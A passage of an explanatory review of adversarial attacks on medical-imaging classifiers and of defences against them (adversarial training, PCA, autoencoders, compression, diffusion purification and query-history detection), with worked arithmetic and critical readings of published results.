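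Take a patient with pneumonia, to whom the network gives a probability of 0.9 on the clean X-ray and 0.6 on the attacked one. The first term is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. The second is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.226$$

With β = 1 the total loss is about 0.33, and with β = 5, the value Mouton and colleagues used, it is about 1.24. A useless network that answers 0.5 for every image is perfectly stable, so its second term is zero and its loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 whatever β is. The informative network therefore has the lower loss at β = 1, but the useless one has the lower loss at β = 5. Real training finds better options than either, but the example shows how a large β can make a network more stable by pushing its answers towards 0.5.

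### Results on medical images

Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, trained three networks to recognise cancer. One used 2,600 lung nodules from CT scans, one used 1,696 lesions from mammograms and one used 4,000 brain lesions from MRI. They trained the defended versions on batches containing equal numbers of clean images and images altered by a seven-step PGD attack.

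On clean images, the undefended networks had an accuracy of 75.41% on CT, 76.43% on mammograms and 93.64% on MRI. PGD at a test budget of 0.002 cut this to 26.92%, 27.68% and 24.32%. Under the same attack, the networks trained on attacked images scored 67.72%, 63.39% and 87.20%, so the training recovered most of the lost accuracy.

A budget of 0.002 is only about half a grey level on the 0-to-255 scale, though, and the protection weakened as the test budget grew. Joel and colleagues found that training with a larger budget helped only up to a point, beyond which the network stopped learning and did badly on both clean and attacked images. Their results table covers only attacked images, so it doesn't show how much accuracy was lost on ordinary patients' unaltered images. They also noted that Hirano and colleagues had found little benefit from adversarial training on skin images, retinal scans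 and chest X-rays. Joel and colleagues attributed the disagreement to differences in training, such as using a one-step attack instead of an iterative one.

(The same study turned up a use for attacks that needs no retraining. Leaving out the fifth of the test images that PGD could flip most easily raised the undefended networks' accuracy on the rest by 3.7 to 5.9 percentage points. Joel and colleagues suggested sending such images to a radiologist.)

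The benchmark in Dong's survey is more demanding because it uses budgets of up to 8/255, or eight grey levels, and AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The figures below are accuracies for ResNet-18 networks on two-way diagnoses from retinal photographs and skin images. "PGD training" is Mądry's method with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Retina, clean | Retina, 4/255 | Retina, 8/255 | Skin, clean | Skin, 4/255 | Skin, 8/255 |
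|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.9% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| PGD training | 58.8% | 52.3% | 42.1% | 61.2% | 48.4% | 34.8% |
| TRADES | 62.1% | 46.3% | 25.4% | 62.3% | 41.5% | 18.9% |

Dong and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on clean images as slight. That is fair for skin images, where accuracy fell by about three percentage points. On retinal images, it fell by 9 to 12 points, from only 71%.

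Low clean accuracy also makes robust accuracy hard to interpret. A variant called MART has the highest robust accuracy on retinal images at 8/255, at 49.2%, but its clean accuracy is only 55.0%. With two classes, a network that gave nearly every patient the same answer could do about as well. It would also be very hard to attack, because its answer would hardly depend on the image. Such a network would be much like the vague one in the TRADES example, and reporting robust accuracy without clean accuracy would hide the problem.

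In the table, TRADES has higher clean accuracy than PGD training but is less robust, as one would expect from a method with an adjustable weight. But TRADES was worse on both measures when the networks graded retinal disease into four classes, and slightly better on both in a much larger network, Wide-ResNet-28-10.

The size of the network made more difference than the choice between the two methods. On the four-class task, the large network trained with PGD reached 57.9% accuracy on clean images and 41.5% under AutoAttack at 8/255. MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, reached 44.9% and 24.2%. Dong's results suggest that a larger network is better for clinics that use adversarial training. Rodriguez and colleagues advised clinics without security expertise to choose the smallest adequate network, but their networks were undefended.

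Hiding the weights gives little protection if the attacker can query the network. Square Attack, which needs only the network's outputs, cut the ordinary retinal classifier's accuracy to 0.0% at 8/255 and the PGD-trained one's to 43.8%, almost as low as AutoAttack did. An attacker who can neither see the weights nor query the network has to transfer an attack from a substitute, and PGD training helped more against transferred attacks. When Dong's group computed PGD attacks on a MobileNetV2 and transferred them to the ResNet-18 at 8/255, the ordinary retinal classifier fell from 71.3% to 10.4%, while the PGD-trained one fell only from 58.8% to 55.8%. An attacker who guessed the defence could train the substitute the same way, and those attacks would probably transfer better.

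The evidence is thinner for newer kinds of model. Dong's group also fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on attacked chest X-rays from one collection and tested it on three others. They concluded that its robustness carried over well, but the best of the three training methods gave AUCs under attack of 0.694, 0.541 and 0.505, where 0.5 is guessing. Their conclusion therefore holds for only one of the three collections.

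### Where the lost accuracy goes

Mouton and colleagues measured the exchange on five sets of small medical images, 32 pixels square. They tuned an ordinary network and a TRADES-trained one for each, and attacked both with AutoAttack at 4/255. Their measure was balanced accuracy, which is the accuracy for each class averaged over the classes, so that a common diagnosis can't dominate the score. The ordinary networks fell to zero on every set (one of them got a single image right). The TRADES-trained networks did as follows:

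| Images | Clean | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| Chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| Retinal scans (OctMNIST) | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| Organs on CT (OrganSMNIST) | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| Breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST) | 74.75% | 64.79% |

Training on attacked images lowered the score on clean tissue slides by 12.5 points, from the ordinary network's 88.55%, and on clean retinal scans by 10.3 points, from 82.90%. Across all five datasets, the drop ranged from 2 to 12 points.

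These figures give a rough break-even point. If a share *p* of the tissue slides is attacked, the ordinary network gets 88.55% × (1 − *p*) right and the defended one 76.08% × (1 − *p*) + 57.45% × *p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 18%, or about 15% for the retinal scans. Below that, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes. No hospital has reported an attack rate close to one image in six. However, this calculation treats all errors alike, while attackers choose the errors that benefit them, so an insurer might accept the loss of accuracy on clean images at a far lower attack rate than a hospital would.

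The loss comes from what the network uses to make its diagnosis. Suppose that 10,000 pixels are on average 0.004 brighter in diseased lungs than in healthy ones, and that each pixel also varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. No radiologist could see the difference, but averaging the pixels shrinks the random variation by a factor of 100, to 0.001, which puts the two groups four standard deviations apart. A cut-off halfway between them classifies about 98% of images correctly.

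An attacker with a budget of 0.01 can darken all those pixels and lower the average by 0.01, which is more than twice the gap, so every diseased lung now has a lower average than the healthy ones. Suppose there is also a visible shadow, 0.1 brighter than its surroundings, that gives the right answer in 85% of patients. A change of 0.01 can hide it only in borderline cases. Ordinary training relies mainly on the faint signal. Under attack, that signal always gives the wrong answer, so adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero and the classifier relies on the shadow instead. Clean accuracy drops from 98% to 85%, and robust accuracy rises from nearly nothing to a little under 85%.

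Researchers call the first kind of signal a non-robust feature. Mouton and colleagues tested whether real medical images contain such features, using an experiment that Ilyas and others had devised for everyday photographs. They took training images that a network classified correctly and picked a wrong class for each at random. They then altered each image by at most 4/255 until the network gave that wrong class, and relabelled the image to match. To a specialist, the resulting dataset would look like ordinary scans with random labels, because only the faint pattern added by the attack connected each image to its label.

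A new network trained on these apparently mislabelled images still scored 59.24% on genuine, correctly labelled tissue slides (guessing gives 11%) and 81.62% on genuine chest X-rays (guessing gives 50%). So the faint patterns do predict disease, at least in images from the same source.

Han and colleagues explain the same drop in accuracy using the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. When the attack budget ε is small, the worst-case loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of these slopes. Reducing the worst-case loss flattens the network's response to every small change in the image, including the changes that separate one disease from another.

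#### Two exceptions

Adversarial training doesn't always reduce performance on clean images. Dong's group trained a network to report 14 chest conditions from 8,000 X-rays. Its clean AUC was 0.710 with ordinary training, 0.714 with PGD training at 8/255 and 0.736 with PGD training at 4/255. They suggest that chest X-rays are so alike that slightly attacked copies serve as useful extra training data. This is plausible because the sample was small, and almost any extra data tends to help a small sample. The AUC with ordinary training was also rather low, since Bortsova and colleagues got between 0.75 and 0.78 from networks trained on a much larger part of the same collection.

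The other exception is poor-quality images. Mouton's group tested their networks on blurred, noisy, compressed and otherwise degraded copies of the test images. The adversarially trained networks did better than the ordinary ones on four of the five sets, scoring 45.78% against 24.89% on tissue slides and 60.90% against 27.72% on retinal scans. If that held for real differences between hospitals, it would be a better argument for adversarial training than the attacks are, since image quality varies at every hospital. But the degradation was artificial, and the ordinary networks had not been trained on degraded images, which would take much less computation than adversarial training. When Han's group took networks trained on one hospital's X-rays and tested them on 22,433 from another source, their best adversarially trained model was slightly worse than the ordinary one at recognising an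 enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse.

### Small datasets and rare diseases

Han's group set out to show that the loss of accuracy is avoidable. Standard adversarial training lowered the AUC significantly with modest datasets (3,081 slices of knee MRI, 6,691 patches of lung CT), but the gap was smaller with 191,027 chest X-rays. The gap shrank further when the group changed the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them to a fixed average and spread. Because attacked and clean images produce different signals, the group gave the network a separate set of these layers for each and shared all the other weights. The resulting model did not differ significantly from an ordinary model on clean images.

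But somebody has to choose which set of layers to use for each new image, because the clean set preserves the accuracy and the other set provides the robustness. A clinic that knew which images had been attacked could reject them and wouldn't need the second set. Hao, Arefan and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*. When they tried the two-set design on mammograms, its AUC was about 0.55 on both clean and attacked images. The finding of "no significant difference" is also weaker than it sounds, because the main test set held 202 scans and Han's group counted only *p* < 0.001 as significant.

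Adversarial training worked worst for rare diseases. Only 2.4% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and the adversarially trained models were less accurate and less stable at diagnosing it than the ordinary model, even with the full dataset. Averaging the results over all the diseases would hide this difference.

In Han's study, adversarial training also led networks to rely more on pixels related to the disease, which is a benefit even without attackers. Six radiologists rated maps of the pixels that most affected each network's answer, from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (points clearly to it). On chest X-rays, the maps averaged 0.57 for the ordinary network, 2.20 for the adversarially trained one, and 2.69 for the version with two sets of layers. This fits the explanation above, since a network that no longer uses invisible patterns has to rely more on visible ones.

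Hao's group, at the University of Pittsburgh, tried another way to recover accuracy on small breast-imaging datasets. They used 4,346 mammogram images from one American institution and 5,202 from a public Chinese collection. On the Chinese collection, training on attacked images alone lowered the AUC on clean images from 0.649 to 0.455, which is worse than guessing. Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images gave an AUC of 0.678 on clean images and 0.663 under attack.

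The paper's own method, adversarially robust feature learning (ARFL), adds a term to the loss that is meant to reward features closely tied to the diagnosis. On the American images, it raised the AUC of the half-and-half method from 0.657 to 0.693 on clean images and from 0.596 to 0.678 under attack. TRADES scored 0.637 on clean images and 0.632 under attack. On the Chinese images, ARFL raised both AUCs by 0.01, well within the variation between test runs.

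There are two reasons to discount these results. The test attack had a budget of 0.0001, which is a hundredth of the budget used in training and about one fortieth of a grey level. Hao and colleagues chose it to keep the change invisible, but changes a hundred times larger are often invisible too, so the experiment is weak evidence of how ARFL would hold up against a normal attack. The second reason is the formula, which multiplies each feature by the label (+1 or −1) and then takes the absolute value, which removes the label. As printed, the term rewards strong signals in the network's last layers whether or not they are related to cancer. The method may still help, but probably not for the stated reason.

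### Learning the attack instead of the disease

In *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks*, Carey reports results that the same Pittsburgh laboratory presented at a radiology conference in 2023, including a failure that is easy to mistake for success. The attack used a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, to insert features that make a mammogram look cancerous or healthy.

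| Training | AUC, clean | AUC, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.668 | 0.461 |
| Routine adversarial training | 0.412 | 0.999 |
| LIDA | 0.630 | 0.637 |

The network scored an AUC of 0.999 on attacked mammograms but did worse than guessing on clean ones, so its high score can't come from recognising cancer. The researchers called the problem label leakage. Presumably the generator added cancer-like features to images of healthy breasts and healthy-looking features to images of diseased ones, leaving traces in both. A network that learned to spot these traces could get the right answer by reversing what the image appeared to show, but doing the same with a clean mammogram would give the wrong answer.

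The proposed remedy, label-independent data augmentation (LIDA), alters training images in a way that doesn't depend on the diagnosis. With LIDA, the suspicious score disappears, and the AUC is about 0.63 on both clean and attacked images. That is a small loss on clean images and a clear gain on attacked ones, though the results come from a single institution. Testing only on attacked images would have made routine adversarial training look like a nearly perfect defence.

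Training with PGD can overfit in a less dramatic way. The network keeps improving on attacked versions of its training images after it stops improving on attacked versions of new ones. Mouton's group therefore set some images aside, attacked them during training and stopped training when the network performed best on them. This is harder with small medical datasets because the images set aside can't be used for training.

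### Computing time

Training on attacked images takes much more computation than ordinary training. With ten PGD steps, each batch needs ten backward passes through the network to build the attack and one more to update the weights, which is about eleven times the usual work. Mouton's group put the actual figure at about ten times, and they tried fewer training settings for some of the defended networks to save time.

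Dong's group measured smaller ratios for classifiers. On one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, a pass through 960 retinal photographs took 16.2 seconds with ordinary training, 53.5 with PGD training and 56.0 with TRADES. For networks that outline organs or lesions, the ratio was nearly eleven. Over 100 passes, PGD training of the retinal classifier took an hour and a half instead of 27 minutes, which is practical for any research group. At the same speed per image, 100 passes through 191,027 X-rays would take about 12 days instead of four. The developer needs this extra time again whenever the model is retrained, but the finished network reads an image in the clinic as fast as an undefended one.

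### Attacks outside the budget

All of this training assumes that an attacker will change no pixel by more than ε. Protection is incomplete even within that limit and usually weakens gradually beyond it. The min-max formula covers only the changes included in its inner search, and an attacker may alter the image in other ways.

Pal and colleagues tested this defense directly with an image-generator attack that redraws the whole chest X-ray, with no limit on how much any single pixel can change. They first attacked a classifier for 15 conditions that had an AUC of 0.80 on clean images. They then retrained the classifier twice, once with attacked images as half of the training samples and once with three-quarters.

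| Attack | No defence | Half attacked | Three-quarters attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.523 | 0.568 | 0.581 |
| PGD | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.599 |
| Image generator | 0.444 | 0.494 | 0.536 |

Retraining on attacked images helped against every attack tested, and using more of these images helped more. But a score of 0.536 is barely better than guessing, and even against plain PGD the classifier recovered only about a third of the performance it had lost. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, likewise concludes that adversarial training rarely restores the original performance.

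The experiment is an unfairly harsh test of training on attacked images, because Pal and colleagues used a procedure that takes less computation. They added generated images to the training set and retrained, without computing fresh attacks at every step. Dong's results suggest that computing fresh attacks throughout training would have worked better against PGD, but it would give no guarantee against the image generator.

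A developer could in principle put the generator inside the training loop, since the "max" in Mądry's formula can range over any set of changes that a computer can search. Each training step would then require running a large image generator many times for every X-ray in the batch. The classifier would be trained against that generator, and an attacker could use a different one.

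## Does stripping detail from an image remove the attack?

Unlike adversarial training, which changes the classifier, input dimensionality reduction in its simplest form changes only the image. A program removes detail from the image before the classifier receives it, in the hope of removing the attack too. In the earlier linear classifier example, the diagnosis flipped because 50,176 pixels each pushed the score by 0.0001. An attack like that depends on changing many numbers, so if a few hundred numbers can describe the same X-ray, the attacker has far fewer to change.

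Stripping detail is appealing because defenders don't have to guess the attack or the size of its perturbation in advance, and often don't have to retrain the classifier. But it assumes that the perturbation is in the detail being removed.

### Principal component analysis

The oldest of these methods, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the patterns in which a set of training images differ most. One pattern might be overall brightness, and another a contrast between the top and bottom of the picture. Any image is the average image plus some amount of each pattern. PCA keeps the *k* patterns that vary most and drops the rest:

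$$\hat{x} = \mu + V_k V_k^{\top}(x-\mu)$$

Here *x* is the image as a list of pixel values, μ is the average training image, and the columns of *V*ₖ are the *k* patterns, each scaled to length 1 and at right angles to the others. Multiplying by *V*ₖ^⊤ gives *k* numbers that measure how much of each pattern the image contains, and multiplying those numbers by *V*ₖ turns them back into an image. If an attacker has added a perturbation δ, *V*ₖ*V*ₖ^⊤δ is the part that remains.

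Take an image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 1,024 dimensions, and keep 100 of them. A random perturbation spreads its squared length about evenly over all 1,024, so the share of its length that survives is about

$$\sqrt{100/1024} \approx 0.31$$

If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 on a coin toss, the perturbation has a length of 0.01 × √1,024 = 0.32, and about 0.10 of that gets through.

Attackers don't use random noise, though. Suppose overall brightness is one of the 100 kept patterns. Brightening every pixel by 0.01 also gives a perturbation of length 0.32, but the projection leaves it unchanged because it is made entirely of a kept pattern. PCA therefore doesn't weaken any perturbation that an attacker builds from those patterns. If the attack was computed on an undefended classifier, PCA will usually remove some of it, but a smaller share than it removes from random noise. That share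 depends on how far the classifier relied on the discarded patterns.

PCA leaves the informed attacker fewer directions to search. But the classifier must respond to the patterns PCA keeps to make a diagnosis, and the attacker can exploit those same patterns.

PCA's ranking is a problem in medicine because it depends on how much each pattern varies, regardless of what the pattern reveals about disease. Suppose differences in exposure make whole 1,024-pixel images brighter or darker with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance along that pattern is 1,024 × 0.1² ≈ 10. Now suppose 5% of patients have a 3 × 3 pixel nodule, always in the same place and 0.3 brighter than its surroundings. The variance along that pattern is 9 × 0.3² × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.04, more than 250 times smaller, so PCA could easily keep the exposure differences and discard the nodule. Real nodules also appear in different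 places, which lowers the variance further.

Researchers at King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals applied PCA to a network's features instead of the pixels. In *Enhancing resilience against adversarial attacks in medical imaging* (2024), they fine-tuned a large ResNet on chest X-rays, extracted features from original and attacked images, compressed them with PCA and used them for adversarial training. They reported a "performance retention rate" above 90%. That figure is for the combined method, and the stated purpose of PCA was to make the training more efficient, so the result provides little evidence about PCA as a defence.

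### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder that compresses the image into a smaller set of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. With only linear layers and a squared-error loss, the network would keep the same patterns as PCA, but ordinary autoencoders can learn more complicated ones. The hope is that an autoencoder trained only on clean scans will rebuild the anatomy but not the attack.

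*Deep Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues, 2020), the breast-tissue comparison mentioned earlier, tested this idea in three positions. In the original classifier, VGG16, a pre-trained convolutional network, turned each image into features, and a small dense network turned the features into a diagnosis. The researchers attacked this classifier with FGSM, PGD and a close relative of PGD, then counted how many of the images that had fooled it were classified correctly with each defence. The figures are averages over three runs.

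| Defence | How it works | Existing attacks corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder before the network | Rebuilds the image, original weights kept | 70.5% |
| Autoencoder in the middle | Rebuilds VGG16's features, original weights kept | 60.4% |
| Encoder in the middle | Compresses the features for a newly trained dense network | 64.3% |
| Retraining on attacked images | Adds the attacked images to the training data | 92.0% |

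The test of retraining was easy because it used the same attacked images that had been added to the training data, and retraining did badly against new ones. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues also fooled the three reduced models with new attacks, but the perturbations were now visible to the eye.

This is the study's most interesting result, but also its least measured. The evidence consists of example pictures, and the study neither reports perturbation sizes nor tests whether pathologists could spot the altered slides. Bortsova's group had found that perturbations are harder to see on pathology slides than on chest X-rays, so a visible one on a slide is probably fairly large. If so, the reduction in detail forced the attacker to make bigger changes, which helps when someone looks at the slide but does not help in a system that sends the image straight to the software.

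The study also describes accuracy as "similar" after the defences but gives no figures for clean images. As with adversarial training, this omission could hide a classifier that gives nearly every patient the same label. A classifier that labelled every slide "healthy" would be right on every attacked healthy slide, perhaps half of all the attacked slides or more. The researchers also didn't report how long the extra layers took to run.

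*Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* (Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq, 2024) reports discouraging results for an autoencoder placed in front of three classifiers that sorted children's chest X-rays into normal, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. Accuracy on clean images was between 82.6% and 86%. FGSM and PGD lowered it to between 28% and 38%, and the autoencoder brought it back to between 31% and 49%. Guessing would give about 33%. The best improvement was 16 percentage points, and in one setting the autoencoder lowered accuracy by four points.

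One possible reason is that this autoencoder didn't reduce the number of dimensions. Its narrowest layer holds 56 × 56 × 32 = 100,352 numbers, twice as many as the image has pixels, so it could in principle copy the image with the attack included. Training also used clean images as both input and target, which gave the autoencoder no examples of perturbations to remove.

The measurements also have problems. Accuracy under attack was about the same at a budget of 0.001, a quarter of a grey level, as at 0.4, which would ruin any X-ray. For clean images, one table lists a weighted recall of 0.33 to 0.38 and another lists an accuracy of 83% to 86%, although the two metrics are equal by definition. Ashraf and colleagues also didn't report results for clean images passed through the autoencoder.

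They do describe an earlier case in which cleaning the image did harm. In 2022, Kansal and others tested three versions of a denoiser on COVID-19 classifiers. Against white-box attacks, it raised accuracy by up to 74 percentage points. Against black-box attacks, one version made no difference and the other two lowered accuracy by 26 and 31 points.

### Rounding and compression

Much simpler programs can also remove detail. Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. JPEG compression divides the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, usually rounding the finest patterns the most.

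With 3 bits per pixel there are eight levels, spaced 1/7 apart, or about 0.14. A change of 0.01 looks certain to vanish in the rounding, and for most pixels it does. But if the pixel values are spread evenly over the range, about 7% of them lie so close to a rounding boundary that the change carries them across, and each of those jumps by the full 1/7. In the linear classifier with its weights of ±0.01, the attack then moves the score by about

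$$50{,}176 \times 0.07 \times \tfrac{1}{7} \times 0.01 \approx 5.02$$

which is what it achieved without any rounding. The attack survives in fewer, larger pieces. (Black backgrounds, common in medical images, would drop out of the sum, because a pixel near 0 is far from a boundary.)

The rounding can erase faint lesions. For example, a shadow with a brightness of 0.60 on tissue of 0.55 disappears because both values round to 4/7.

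The best-known early test of such methods used everyday photographs. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, attacked a ResNet-50 that was right about 76% of ImageNet pictures. They tried 3-bit rounding, JPEG at quality 75 out of 100, and three more elaborate transformations:

- Cropping averaged the network's answers over 30 random pieces of the picture, each enlarged to full size.
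- Total variation minimisation dropped about half the pixels at random and rebuilt the smoothest picture consistent with the others.
- Quilting rebuilt the picture from a stock of a million small patches, all cut from clean photographs.

Transforming the attacked pictures helped a good deal, and helped much more once the network had trained on transformed pictures. Quilting then defeated 80% to 90% of the attacks, but these were attacks computed on the original network. When Guo and colleagues gave the attacker the retrained network, though not the transformation, rounding and JPEG turned out to be weak defences, in line with the arithmetic above. The other three did better:

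| Transformation | Clean | FGSM | Iterative FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.4% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| Total variation minimisation | 66.3% | 31.4% | 41.0% |
| Quilting | 69.7% | 39.6% | 33.2% |

These results looked strong in 2017, when a network adversarially trained only on FGSM scored 69.2% against FGSM and 5.1% against the iterative version. Guo's group credited the success of their best methods to random choices and to steps through which an attacker can't compute a gradient. Researchers have since found general ways round both, so the table is better read as a record of what a partly informed attacker could do at the time.

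Medical researchers have tried rounding too. Ashraf and colleagues summarise a 2020 study in which Tripathi and Mishra trained COVID-19 classifiers on X-rays with pixel values grouped into intervals. Their "fuzzy" grouping recovered up to 37 points of accuracy after FGSM attacks and up to 45 after PGD attacks. Ordinary rounding recovered 36.5 and 44.5, so nearly all of the benefit came from the rounding. The fuzzy version was also slow to apply.

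Simple filtering has had mixed results on a related task, outlining a nodule instead of classifying it. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* scored the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one, with 1 as a perfect match. Denoising the image raised the score under one attack from 0.47 to 0.57, recovering about a third of the loss the attack had caused. Under another attack, the score rose by 0.015, which was not statistically significant.

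### Purification with diffusion models

Newer defences replace the detail they discard with detail from an image generator. Purification does this with a diffusion model, a generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. It adds random noise to the suspect image, then uses the model to remove that noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) points out that purification has much in common with compression methods that aim for realistic output, since both try to move an attacked image back into the range of natural images.

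Karami, Nemati and colleagues (2025), in *MedFedPure*, write the noisy image as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,z$$

where *x*₀ is the image as it arrived, *z* is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the number of steps *t* grows. With their settings, about 100 steps out of 1,000 bring ᾱ down to 0.9. The noise on each pixel then has a standard deviation of 0.32, and a perturbation of 0.01 seems hopelessly buried.

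Adding noise is not enough to drown out the attack, because the attack's changes add up while the noise mostly cancels. In the linear classifier, the attack would still move the score by about 4.8, and the noise would typically move it by only 0.7. The denoising therefore has to remove most of the attack by rebuilding the picture without the faint pattern. Adding more noise makes that easier but also hides more of the original. As a result, the rebuilt picture can belong to a different class from the input, which Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, call "purification error". In a chest X-ray, the noise might hide a small nodule, and a model that had seen mostly healthy lungs would presumably fill the gap with healthy lung.

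Nguyen and colleagues found a way to use more noise while keeping the rebuilt picture close to the original. Their method correctly classified 44.23% of ImageNet photographs under AutoAttack at 4/255, 2.07 points above the previous best. It still got more than half wrong, though it had to choose among 1,000 classes.

#### Results on medical images

Karami and colleagues built their defence for hospitals that train a shared model without pooling their scans. A detector tries to reconstruct each scan, and the system purifies only those the detector reconstructs badly. They tested the defence on a public set of 3,000 brain MRI images, with and without tumours, using seven steps of PGD at a budget of 0.015. Accuracy under attack was 87.33%, compared with 49.50% for an earlier defence based on adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 97.67%, compared with 98.33%.

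Purification may not account for most of this gain, though the result appears to be the best for purification on medical images. The detector is set to flag the 18% of scans with the largest reconstruction errors. If it ranked scans within a test set where every scan had been attacked, the system purified only 18% of them, which can't explain a gain of 38 points over the other defence. The same rule would purify 18% of scans on a day with no attacks. The study leaves attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

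In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) tested CLIPure, which purifies the list of numbers that the image-and-text model CLIP computes from an image, rather than the image's pixels. The table shows accuracy under PGD, without and then with CLIPure, for a model made by averaging the weights learned at five simulated hospitals.

| Images | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 |
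|---|---|---|---|
| Organs on CT | 77.0% → 73.8% | 64.4% → 63.3% | 49.1% → 53.2% |
| Colorectal tissue slides | 37.8% → 39.0% | 20.3% → 24.6% | 12.4% → 19.2% |
| Kidney cells | 3.7% → 3.7% | 0.4% → 0.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Fime and colleagues conclude that CLIPure consistently improves robustness, but for this model the figures show small gains on tissue slides, a gain on CT only at the largest budget, and no gain on kidney cells. They attribute the failure on kidney cells to the fine detail that the task depends on. The largest gain, about seven points, came at a budget where the change was perceptible by their own measure of image similarity. Another way of combining the hospitals' models gave much bigger gains on CT and tissue slides, but there accuracy rose as the attack got stronger, which is hard to explain.

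How well purification works also depends on how the attacker changes the image. *NAPPure* (2025) argues that standard purification addresses one kind of attack, which adds a perturbation to the pixels. The image generator that Pal's group used redraws the whole X-ray. Its output may already look like a natural image, which would leave a purifier little to correct.

### What happens to ordinary patients?

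All of these methods assume that fine, faint detail doesn't matter much. That is roughly true for a photograph of a dog, but in a medical image the finding may be a hairline fracture, a few specks of calcium in a breast or the texture of cell nuclei. Mouton's experiments also showed that classifiers get part of their accuracy from patterns too faint to see, and stripping out faint detail will remove those patterns too.

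*Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification* measured how lost detail affects a neural network's classification of unattacked X-rays of scaphoid fractures, which are easily missed breaks in a small wrist bone. Blurring was among the most harmful changes because it hid the edges that the network used to find subtle fracture lines. Moderate JPEG compression and resizing did less damage, but light JPEG compression is one of the weaker defences.

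Guo's retrained networks lost 6 to 11 points of accuracy on unattacked photographs. *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion* reports that diffusion-purified images often lie further from the original than the attacked images do, and lack critical information. Pei et al., in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, attribute this to methods that damage both coarse and fine structure, and propose taking the coarse structure from the attacked image instead of rebuilding it. This should preserve large features, such as the outline of a lung, better than small ones, such as a speck of calcium.

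Some results suggest that removing detail can improve accuracy on ordinary images. In *A denoising autoencoder–enhanced ResNet 50 framework for explainable brain tumor classification*, a brain MRI classifier did worse on ordinary scans when the researchers removed its autoencoder. The classifier had been trained with the autoencoder, and scanners produce real noise that is worth removing. For skin cancer, *A state-of-the-art review of diffusion model applications* describes a method that purifies the image at several sizes and merges the results to preserve structure.

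Overall accuracy can also hide the harm. If a filter removes only the smallest tumours, and these appear in 1% of a clinic's scans, accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. A useful test would report sensitivity by lesion size on clean images, with and without the defence, but none of the medical defence studies described here did so.

### Processing time

The simple methods need little computation. Projecting a 224 by 224 image onto 100 patterns and back takes about ten million multiplications, while a ResNet-50 needs around four billion for a single diagnosis. In the scaphoid study, blurring or resizing added about 1 millisecond to a process that took 6 to 8. CLIPure made each diagnosis take about 1.8 times as long.

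Diffusion is far slower. On an H100 graphics processor, Nguyen's method took 1.08 seconds per photograph, and the older methods in the comparison took 4 to 47 seconds. A one-second delay is negligible for a single chest X-ray, but a CT scan of 300 slices would take more than five minutes at that speed and nearly four hours with the slowest method. These estimates don't account for CT slices typically having four times as many pixels as the test photographs. Purifying only flagged scans, as Karami's group did, would shorten the average wait, but the group still lists speed as something to improve before hospitals could use the system in real time.

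## Can a record of earlier queries reveal an attack while it is being built?

Adversarial training and detail-stripping both deal with one image at a time. But an attacker who can't see the classifier's weights often has to send it a long series of images before finding one that fools it. A defender who keeps a record of past queries can look for such a series and step in before the attack is finished.

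Without the weights, an attacker can't calculate the gradient and has to estimate it by changing the image slightly and measuring how the probability changes. The changes must be small because larger ones give a poor estimate of the slope at the original image. For the linear classifier in the first section, testing one pixel at a time would take 50,177 queries, one for the original and one for each altered pixel. Practical attacks change many pixels at once and need far fewer queries, but most of those queries are still the same picture with small differences. In *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), six attacks on an undefended ImageNet classifier needed between 346 and 15,425 queries on average.

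### The prediction-similarity layer

Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues tested this idea in their breast-tissue study, alongside the autoencoders. They added a "prediction similarity" layer outside the classifier, which leaves its weights alone. For each query, the layer works roughly like this:

1. It stores the user, the image, the predicted class and the probability of that class.
2. It compares the image with all the earlier ones and stores the distance to the closest.
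3. It updates two counts. The distance alarm is the number of earlier images closer than a set threshold. The prediction alarm is the number of times the probability of the class has gone down, as it would while somebody pushed the image towards a different diagnosis.
4. If the record looks suspicious, it returns a different class from the one the classifier predicted.

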